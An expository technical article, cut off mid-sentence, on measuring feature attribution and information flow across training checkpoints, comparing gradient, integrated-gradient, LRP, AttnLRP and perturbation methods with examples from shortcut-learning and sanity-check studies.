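# Tracking feature attribution and information flow during neural network training

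## What is tracked during a training run

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the program does some task well. Engineers usually follow a training run by tracking the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the accuracy, which is the share of answers it gets right. Neither measures which parts of an input the answers depend on, or how much of the input survives from one stage of processing to the next. Two networks with the same loss and accuracy can differ in both respects, and the difference may only show up later, when the inputs change. Researchers have therefore developed ways to measure both directly at successive points in a run.

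### A small image classifier

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained several small networks on composite pictures called Dominoes. In one version, the top half of each picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half is a small image of a coat or a dress, which the network is trained to classify.

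A picture enters the network as a grid of brightness values and goes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the full list of a layer's activations for one picture is that layer's representation of the picture. The last layer produces two scores, one for "coat" and one for "dress", and the label with the higher score is the network's answer.

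The weights start out random, so the first answers are guesses. To improve them, the training program converts the two scores into probabilities and computes the loss, here $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct garment. A confident correct answer ($p = 0.9$) costs 0.11, an even guess costs 0.69 and a confident mistake ($p = 0.1$) costs 2.30. The program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

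$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate. A run consists of thousands of such steps, or millions, each computed on a small batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step.

Now suppose that every coat in the training set sits under a 0 and every dress under a 1. A network that uses only the digit can reach as low a training loss as one that uses only the garment, so the loss doesn't show which of the two a network uses. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on data matched in this way and then tested it on pictures that mixed the pairings. Accuracy was 0% on the worst combination of digit and garment. The network had learned to use the digit as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used.

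### Attribution and information flow

An attribution method quantifies how much each input feature drives this classifier's output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form, in which each input feature $x_i$ (a word in that paper, a pixel here) receives a relevance score $R(x_i)$ for its contribution to the prediction $f(x)$. Adding up the scores over the digit half and the garment half, and dividing each sum by the total, gives an attribution profile.

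Tracking information flow means measuring what each layer retains of the picture and passes on. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small model trained to read some property from a layer's activations. If a probe can tell coats from dresses using only the tenth layer's activations, on pictures it was not fitted to, then that layer has kept the information needed to distinguish them. Mutual information is a more general measure of the same kind, giving the amount of information, in bits, that one variable carries about another.

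These are separate questions because a network can keep information it doesn't use. In a toy version of the last layer, unit $a$ equals +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and unit $b$ equals +1 for a coat and −1 for a dress. The layer computes the coat score minus the dress score as $5a + 0.5b$. About 91% of the weight is on the digit, so the digit determines the answer whenever it conflicts with the garment, and the network is wrong on every mismatched picture. A probe that reads $b$ still identifies the garment perfectly. Changing the 0.5 to zero removes the garment's effect on the output but doesn't change the probe's accuracy.

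Something close to this happened in the real classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new logistic regression on the activations of the final convolutional layer, just before the scores, using pictures where digit and garment were unrelated. This probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, classified the garment with high accuracy even when the activations came from the network that had scored 0%. The result doesn't show whether the original last layer gave the garment a small weight or none.

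In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect a property that doesn't help a model with its task. They trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still predicted tense from the sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about equally well on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, because accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63% in a companion experiment with random starting vectors. A probe can therefore detect information that a network started with as well as information it learned during training.

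The mismatch also runs the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image classifier that counts black shapes. The classifier holds one vector for each region of the picture and a summary vector from which it computes the answer. The experiments used patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. In the middle layers, replacing a shape's vector in a one-shape picture with the same shape's vector from a two-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes could recover the count from such vectors only weakly. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from the shape vectors with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors did not change the answer. Because the probes were linear, the middle layers may have held the count in a form that a stronger probe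 would find. This limitation does not affect the final-layer result.

Attribution can also mean dividing credit among things other than input features. *LCA* (Loss Change Allocation; Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by its entry in the gradient, and the products add up approximately to that step's change in loss. It found that barely more than half of the weights help reduce the loss at a typical step. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides credit for a prediction among weights, training steps and training examples. It can identify which training pictures led a model to label a new picture "coat", but not which pixels of the new picture the label depends on.

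### Degraded and ambiguous representations

A degraded representation has lost distinctions the task needs. If a layer gives coats and dresses the same activations, later layers that receive only those activations can't distinguish them. *SADL* (2026), a study of collapsing representations, notes that training seldom makes a representation exactly constant. More often the activations concentrate in a few directions, shrink almost to nothing, or support worse predictions than before. Degradation is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also made Dominoes with photographs of cars and trucks in the bottom half, which are much harder to distinguish than coats and dresses. With perfectly matched digits, their probe could no longer recover the bottom half well. This was a serious handicap for telling cars from trucks, though not on the training data, where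 the digit was enough.

Wrong answers alone do not establish degradation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the label is 0 or 1, the score for class 0 is always 0, and the score for class 1 is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model picks the class with the higher score, so it always answers "class 0", but the label can be read exactly from the class 1 score and is lost only in that final choice.

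A representation is ambiguous when it could stand for more than one class, concept or cue. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

Two classes may overlap in activation space, so that a vector from the region shared by some coats and some dresses could belong to either class. This is also degradation if people can easily tell the pictures apart, but not if the picture itself is a blur that could be a long coat or a dress, because then the network hasn't lost any information.

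A single neuron may respond to two unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such a neuron polysemantic if changing its activation also affects behaviour tied to both concepts. For example, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined a skin lesion classifier whose training photographs often contained a coloured patch. Some neurons in its last layer responded to the lesion, some to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and some to both lesion and patch. A high activation in a mixed neuron does not reveal which of the two is in the photograph. Reading many neurons together can resolve this ambiguity, because the whole activation vector may still separate the two.

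Two cues may also always occur together, as the digit and the garment do in the matched Dominoes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier can go by the animal and another by the background, and both are perfect on the training data. They also give the same answers on similar pictures, but one labelled picture of a cow in a desert is enough to separate them. A network may rely firmly on one of the cues even though these data cannot show which. Attribution can sometimes help even without the desert picture. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes three models that gave identical answers on most of the data while their attribution maps pointed to different visual clues.

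### From finished models to training runs

Most of this work began with finished networks. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finished network is a snapshot of a process, and that a structure inside it can be hard to interpret without knowing when and why it formed. One example is neurons that fire for only one class. They seemed a promising way to understand how a network works until experiments showed that they harmed performance. Later work found that they had formed early in training and remained as leftovers, which studying the final weights alone would not have revealed.

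The practical reason to track a network during training is that a developer who sees it drifting towards a shortcut halfway through a run can still change the data. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares the study of finished models to an autopsy. Tracking became much easier once research groups published language models, such as Pythia, together with their intermediate checkpoints. Early warning is still more a hope than an established practice. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all the evidence for it, researchers found the warning sign by going back over saved checkpoints after they knew how the run had ended.

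### The measuring procedure

Studies differ a good deal in what they measure, but a careful one goes roughly as follows.

1. Save checkpoints throughout the run, more densely where the network changes fast, which is usually near the start. A brief event between two widely spaced checkpoints leaves only a before and an after.
2. Run the same reference inputs through every checkpoint. With a fixed set, changes in the measure come from the weights and not from the data. For the Dominoes classifier the set should include mismatched pictures, since matched ones cannot separate the two cues.
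3. Compute the measure at each checkpoint. A probe needs refitting every time. The directions in which a network encodes a property can rotate during training, so an old probe may fail on information that is still present.
4. Normalise it. Suppose the digit half scores 6 and the garment half 2 at one checkpoint, and 12 and 4 at a later one. The raw scores have doubled because the network's outputs have grown, while the digit's share has stayed at 75%.
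5. Compare the curve with runs from other random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data) and with a run known to be healthy.
6. Test the reading by intervention: change the input feature or the activation that supposedly matters, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Step 5 is easy to skip because it multiplies the compute required. But *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary from seed to seed, and a curve from a single run cannot show how much of its movement is chance. *SADL* sets a usefully strict standard. It pairs each run with a reference run from the same seed, and counts a drop in effective rank (roughly, the number of directions the representations use) only when the 95% confidence bound on the ratio between the two runs is below one. The untrained network is another control, and it takes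 little compute. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which attribution maps looked plausible on networks with random weights, so a pattern already present at step zero is not evidence of learning.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies much of this procedure to a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The study took prompts on which an early checkpoint had failed to follow instructions, ran them through later checkpoints from three successive stages of training, and broke down the relevance scores at each checkpoint by segment of the prompt. The share on the instruction fell fairly steadily, while the shares on the query and the answer moved sharply. The largest changes came during the first stage, when the model was learning from example answers. The study interprets this as training correcting failures by shifting attribution. That may be right, but prompts chosen because one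 checkpoint failed on them will tend to get better results at almost any other checkpoint, and the shift in attribution could accompany the change in answers without causing it.

That is the reason for step 6. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or altering the information in question and checking whether the later computation changes accordingly. On the Dominoes classifier, swapping in a different digit is a cleaner test than blacking out the digit. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so Kirichenko and colleagues warn that the network may treat an empty top half as a 1 and still answer from the digit position. Barez and colleagues point out that if the output stays the same after an intervention removes some piece of information from a layer, the network may simply hold a second copy elsewhere.

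## How attribution methods score input features

An attribution profile is only as reliable as its scores, and researchers compute those scores in several incompatible ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the main families of methods and conclude that every method rests on assumptions, which users rarely see. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orderings would give 1). A developer therefore needs to know what a score measures before interpreting how it changes during training.

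### Gradients

The cheapest score is the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The computation is the one from training, except that the program differentiates with respect to the pixels and not the weights. It takes one forward pass (running the network on the input) and one backward pass (working back through the layers to get the derivatives). For a linear function $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ whatever the input, so it measures sensitivity, not contribution. Multiplying by the input turns it into a contribution at no real extra cost:

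$$s_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the linear case the scores are now $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, which add up to the output.

Both the gradient and gradient times input miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet $x$ is the only feature, and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

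Gradients of a classifier's output probability can shrink during training just because the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the two class scores is $p(1-p)$, which falls about 25-fold, from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. The usual precaution is to attribute the logits instead, which are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities.

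Another limitation of gradient times input is that a feature with value zero always scores zero. Black pixels have value zero in the Dominoes pictures, so the method misses any evidence they provide. For example, a network can recognise a 1 partly by the black pixels where a 0 would have white ones.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by accumulating the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input:

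$$s_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturation example with baseline 0, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope there is 1 for $\alpha < \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is $\tfrac12$ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at 20 to 300.

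Integrated gradients typically fails because of the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, but then $x_i - x_i' = 0$ for every black pixel, so black pixels score zero even when they matter to the prediction. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice that affects the scores. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line, so it gets the whole score. A method that switches the features on one at a time and averages over both possible orders gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

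### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) does not differentiate the network as a whole. It takes the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The standard form is the ε-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

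Here $b_j$ is a constant, or bias, that the unit adds to its weighted sum, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a unit without a bias has relevance 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 3 and 1. Relevance passes unchanged through a function with one input and one output, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule. The governing principle is conservation, meaning that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total:

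$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

The ε-rule takes about as much computation as a plain gradient. But conservation does not guarantee that the input scores add up to the output, because the biases receive relevance too. The saturation example can be written as a small network with one hidden unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - x)$, and output $1 - h$. At $x = 2$, the hidden unit is 0 and the whole output comes from the constant 1, so the ε-rule assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to $x$. Relevance is conserved if the constant counts as a unit, but the score for $x$ is as wrong as the gradient's.

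### Perturbation

The most direct approach is to remove a feature and measure the change. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the simplest version as their standard of comparison:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. If removal means setting $x$ to 0, the saturation example gives $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. The drawback is one extra forward pass per feature. For 200 reference prompts of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) at 50 checkpoints, leave-one-out needs 10 million extra forward passes, whereas a gradient needs 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. Removing whole groups, such as the digit half of a Dominoes picture, is much cheaper, and a group is often all that a profile needs.

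Leave-one-out also fails where features back each other up. With $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, fix this by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is one order, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the max example each feature gets $\tfrac12$. Since $n!$ is astronomically large for an image, methods of the SHAP family approximate the average.

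The scores then depend on what "present" means, which Sarpong and Commey regard as often the most consequential choice in the whole family. One option fills in the missing features with values from other inputs, and another averages over only those inputs that agree with the features still present. The two give very different scores on the matched Dominoes, where every coat sits under a 0. Suppose a network uses only the digit. Under the first option, the garment gets no credit, because random digits replace the missing one and the output changes with them. Under the second, a coat always appears with a 0, so knowing the garment fixes the output as well as knowing the digit does, and each gets about half the credit. The first option describes the network correctly here, but it requires running the network on mismatched pictures that it never encountered in training. The standing weakness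 of perturbation is that a change in output may come from the strangeness of the altered input rather than the loss of the feature.

### Comparing checkpoints

Raw scores from different checkpoints are not on a common scale. For the model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with input $(1, 1)$, gradient times input gives scores equal to the weights. If training moves the weights from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, 3)$, the raw score of $x_1$ doubles from 0.5 to 1, but its share of the total falls from 50% to 25% because the output grows from 1 to 4. A plot of the raw score alone would show $x_1$ rising, even though the network now depends mostly on $x_2$. The raw score still matters, since removing $x_1$ now changes the output by twice as much as before, so it makes sense to plot the total next to the shares.

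Negative scores complicate the division. Two features with scores of 5 and −4 add up to 1, which would give them shares of 500% and −400%. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this by taking absolute values. For a group of features $F$ out of $D$ in all,

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

which gives 56% and 44%. The formula no longer distinguishes evidence for an answer from evidence against it, and that loss turns out to matter below.

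Some studies divide by the largest score instead. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* does this for language models after excluding the start-of-text marker and other special tokens, which often attract disproportionate relevance. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the LRP software library LXT, scales each layer separately in the same way. In the two-weight example, $x_2$ stays at 1 while $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.33, which shows the drop but not the reason for it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* instead ranks the blocks of an image by importance and uses permutation tests to check whether two models' rankings differ by more than chance. Changes of scale don't affect ranks, but ranks would also miss an increase in the top block's share from 51% to 95% of the total.

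No normalisation helps much when the total is close to zero. This can easily happen early in training, when each share is the ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

### AttnLRP and transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain operations that the original LRP rules do not fit. In an attention layer, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys, turns the results into weights, and outputs weighted averages of the values:

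$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The softmax function exponentiates its inputs and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Here $d$ is the length of a key. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early adaptations of LRP left out the transformer's other main component, the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out LRP rules for the whole model in *AttnLRP*.

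Where the network multiplies $N$ computed quantities together, AttnLRP gives each of them $1/N$ of the relevance. Through normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size, relevance passes unchanged, because the obvious linear approximation would hand nearly all of it to a constant. The softmax rule is the unusual one. If $x_i$ are the inputs, $s_i$ the outputs and $R_i'$ the relevance arriving at the outputs, then

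$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i' - s_i\sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

With inputs 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1, the first input receives $1 \times (1 - 0.73) = 0.27$ and the second receives 0. Neither input receives the remaining 0.73.

A softmax over two inputs outputs ½ for each even when both inputs are 0, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. AttnLRP assigns the corresponding relevance to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues report that most earlier variants, which assigned all of this relevance to the inputs, can become numerically unstable. They regard relevance in a constant as preserved, while *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* describes the method as relaxing strict conservation. Under either description, the token scores need not add up to the output, so the shares in a profile are shares of the relevance that reached the tokens.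 The amount the constant absorbs depends on the weights and can change between checkpoints, so a careful study would plot it too.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods by removing tokens from an input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Llama 2 7B predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.9 and CP-LRP, an older variant that treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, scored 7.9. Integrated gradients scored 4.1, gradient times input 0.2 and a random ranking −0.1.

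You et al. ranked the methods differently when they correlated scores with leave-one-out. On BERT, an earlier, smaller language model, classifying the sentiment of short texts, CP-LRP reached a correlation of 0.52, AttnLRP 0.22 and integrated gradients −0.05. On longer film reviews, the two LRP variants scored about the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. They blame the softmax rule for much of the gap. Removing tokens cumulatively measures something different from removing them one at a time, so the two tests don't contradict each other, but together they weaken any claim that one method is the most faithful overall.

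You et al. also found that AttnLRP can score inputs differently in two networks that compute the same function. Their example is $x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP splits the 24 equally between the bracket and $x_3$, then splits the bracket's 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6, so the share of $x_1$ rises from 25% to 50%. This exact problem cannot arise within a single training run, because the code fixes the order of multiplication. But Sundararajan et al. point out that different weights can also produce the same function. If training moved a network from one such setting to another, its LRP profile could change while its behaviour stayed the same.

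AttnLRP's main attraction for tracking is that one backward pass scores every token and every internal activation together. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responded to texts about cold. Switching it off and amplifying another that responded to sweets changed the model's answer about where ice bears live from the Arctic to a candy store. (Scoring the connections between components, known as edge attribution, takes more work.)

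Results on realistic failures are more mixed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applied AttnLRP to the difference between the logits of a model's first wrong token and a token that would have corrected the answer. Only 17 to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a clean pair of such tokens. In those cases, masking about two top-scoring tokens on average was enough to flip the choice, which is decent evidence that the scores reflect something real. But a substantial fraction of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one of them, a small model wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Scores for tokens, or for whole activation vectors, do not show where the arithmetic went wrong.

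### Randomised networks and planted cues

A plausible-looking saliency map, which shows attribution scores pixel by pixel, is poor evidence that an attribution method works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with two tests that most later work builds on. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

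When the network's weights were randomized, the plain gradient maps changed, as they should. So did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed, so they could hardly be describing what the network had learned. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, and rankings by absolute score stayed similar. When the scores kept their signs, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

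Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the multiplication by the input, since a bright shape on a dark background dominates the product whatever the gradient is. In profiles, taking absolute values makes the shares well behaved but discards the sign, which was the part of the score most sensitive to the weights. Summing the signed scores within each group before taking absolute values preserves some of that information.

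*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends partly on the data and the task. When each picture combined two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those it produced for a random network.

Randomisation can show that a method ignores the network, but not that it finds the right feature. Testing that requires a network known to rely on a particular feature. To build such networks, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of easily confused bird species and altered every picture in one class with a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness or hue, or added noise. Since nothing else predicted the label, a network with high test accuracy had to be using the alteration. About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95% test accuracy,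 and in those nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, in regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues then computed the share of attribution given to the planted cue at intermediate points in each training run. As test accuracy rose, the network must have been relying more on the cue, so the share should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with a watermark, and the trend for the other combinations of method and cue was very mild or noisy. The researchers also found that methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, though the absence was just as informative. Attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions, did badly on text. In a model that classified reviews with over 97% accuracy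 purely by whether the articles were "a" or "the", the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

These are among the few direct tests of attribution *during* training. The image experiments covered the gradient, a smoothed gradient, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input), but not integrated gradients or LRP. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It added a coloured patch to between 0 and 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, then tested its own attribution method on ship pictures with the same patch. The proportion of the most salient pixels that fell inside the patch rose with the patch's frequency in training. However, a coloured square in a fixed corner is easy to find, and the paper compares models trained on different training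 sets, not checkpoints of one run.

### The edge-detector objection

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a neural network. If an attribution method mostly traces edges, it is useless for finding out what a network has learned.

Tracking scores on fixed reference inputs during training is a good way to address this objection. An edge detector would produce a flat curve on those inputs, so any change in the curve must come from the weights. However, such a change does not establish that the model relies on the feature.

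The most relevant evidence comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the same watermark on half of each, or no watermark. Networks from the first condition did use the watermark, because their AUROC (a measure of how well they separated the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test pictures where the watermark was uninformative. Clark and colleagues then ran all the networks on the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP.

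In every condition, the watermark's area received about twice the average attribution per pixel when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 42 to 72% of the variance, while whether it had been informative during training explained at most 3%. Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had the high values, left the pictures and the accuracy essentially unchanged but lowered the watermark's score under three of the five methods. For one of these, integrated gradients, the score fell only in networks whose training pictures had included watermarks. Clark and colleagues suspect that salience also explains some well-known attribution results, including those on Atari-playing agents.

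Fixed reference inputs remove the largest of these effects, because whether a picture contains the watermark doesn't change between checkpoints. The 3% figure also applies to individual pictures. The difference was statistically very clear and in the expected direction for all five methods, so an average over many reference inputs might well detect it.

Attribution to the watermark was highest in the networks that had never encountered one, higher than in those that had learned to use it, which is a more serious problem for tracking. Clark and colleagues compared finished networks, not checkpoints. But if the same pattern holds across checkpoints, attribution to the watermark could fall as a classifier pretrained on clean pictures is fine-tuned on watermarked ones, even while the classifier comes to rely on the watermark more. Using the same inputs at every checkpoint would not prevent this,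 because the change comes from the weights.

One control is to train a second network on data where the watermark is equally common but unrelated to the label. This separates the effect of familiarity from that of reliance, but it requires another training run. Zhou and colleagues recommend the less demanding precaution of first trying the planned method on a network known to depend on a particular cue. For tracking, that test should include intermediate checkpoints, since most methods in their experiments failed to detect the growing reliance.

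## How reliance on input features shifts during training

Several research groups have computed attributions, or something close to them, repeatedly during training. A shift in attribution gives developers time to act if it comes before a failure, but otherwise it can only help explain what went wrong. The clearest example so far of an early shift came before an improvement rather than a failure. As agents learned to play video games, attribution moved to the useful objects before scores rose.

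### Shifts in healthy runs

Attribution changes a good deal even when nothing is wrong. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) followed a transformer learning to translate English into French. Such a model chooses each French word using both the English sentence and the French words it has already written, known as the prefix. The study applied LRP to each prediction, scaled the relevance to add up to 1, and divided it between the two:

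$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

where $t$ is the position of the word. The source's share falls as the prefix gets longer, so the study averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length.

A low source share can be a symptom of hallucination, in which the model writes fluent text that has little to do with the source. When the researchers gave a trained model a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every position. But the share also fell during the first stage of an ordinary training run before rising in the second, so an alert triggered by any drop would have been a false alarm in that run.

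After about 20,000 batches, the model distributed relevance over the tokens almost as it would at the end of training. That comparison requires the final model, so a developer can't use it during the run to determine that the attributions have settled.

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, tracked reliance without attribution scores. At each step $t$ they tested whether the network's predictions $\hat{Y}_t$ were statistically independent of a feature $X$ among inputs with the same true label $Y$:

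$$\hat{Y}_t \perp X \mid Y$$

For the Dominoes classifier, this would mean taking only the coat pictures and checking whether the predictions still vary with the digit. The feature can be anything one can compute or look up for each input, such as a patient's age, which a map of pixel scores cannot show. No single test of this kind is reliable for all continuous data, so Penzel and colleagues used the majority result of three tests.

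In the first experiment, the network received 100 numbers, of which only two determined the class. Before training, its predictions depended on 26 of them. By epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it had learned a roughly linear boundary between the classes and depended on three, with an accuracy of about 0.87. Accuracy then stayed flat for about 20 epochs and rose again as the boundary began to bend. After epoch 45, the network depended only on the two useful numbers. In a second experiment, which separated handwritten 3s from 8s, accuracy barely improved after epoch 70 of 500 but the set of features in use kept changing, so a flat accuracy curve does not show that a network's reliance on features has stabilized.

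In the most realistic experiment, Penzel and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of skin lesions, one from random weights and one pretrained on ordinary photographs. After every batch, they tested which of twelve features each network relied on. Both soon depended on about 60% of the features, including the lesion's colour. The pretrained network relied more on irregular borders, while the other relied more on dermoscopic structures, which are patterns that dermatologists look for under magnification. The pretrained network was more accurate, so a developer watching only accuracy would not have noticed that it made little use of a feature that experts consider useful. Both networks also came to depend on age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches in the photograph. The study did not measure whether any of this led to failures later.

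Both networks also appeared to use the photograph's number in the archive, even though neither received it. The numbers run consecutively, so they indicate which collection a photograph came from, and the collections probably differ in ways that a network can detect. The test can't separate a feature from whatever is correlated with it. Penzel and colleagues note that changing a feature the test flags therefore need not change the prediction. The method is also slow, since each test took about 2 seconds and a training step about 0.24. Running three tests on twelve features one after another would take over a minute per step.

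### Attention profiles in game-playing agents

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined repeated attribution with tests of behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that receives an observation, such as a game screen, chooses an action, and gets a reward. Training adjusts its network to collect more reward. "Attention" in the title means the share of attribution that an object receives, not the attention layers of a transformer.

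The study computed an attribution profile in two passes of LRP. The first divided the output score among the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer and kept the smallest set that held at least 90% of the relevance. The second started from each of these neurons and went back to the pixels. The profile for an object $o$ is

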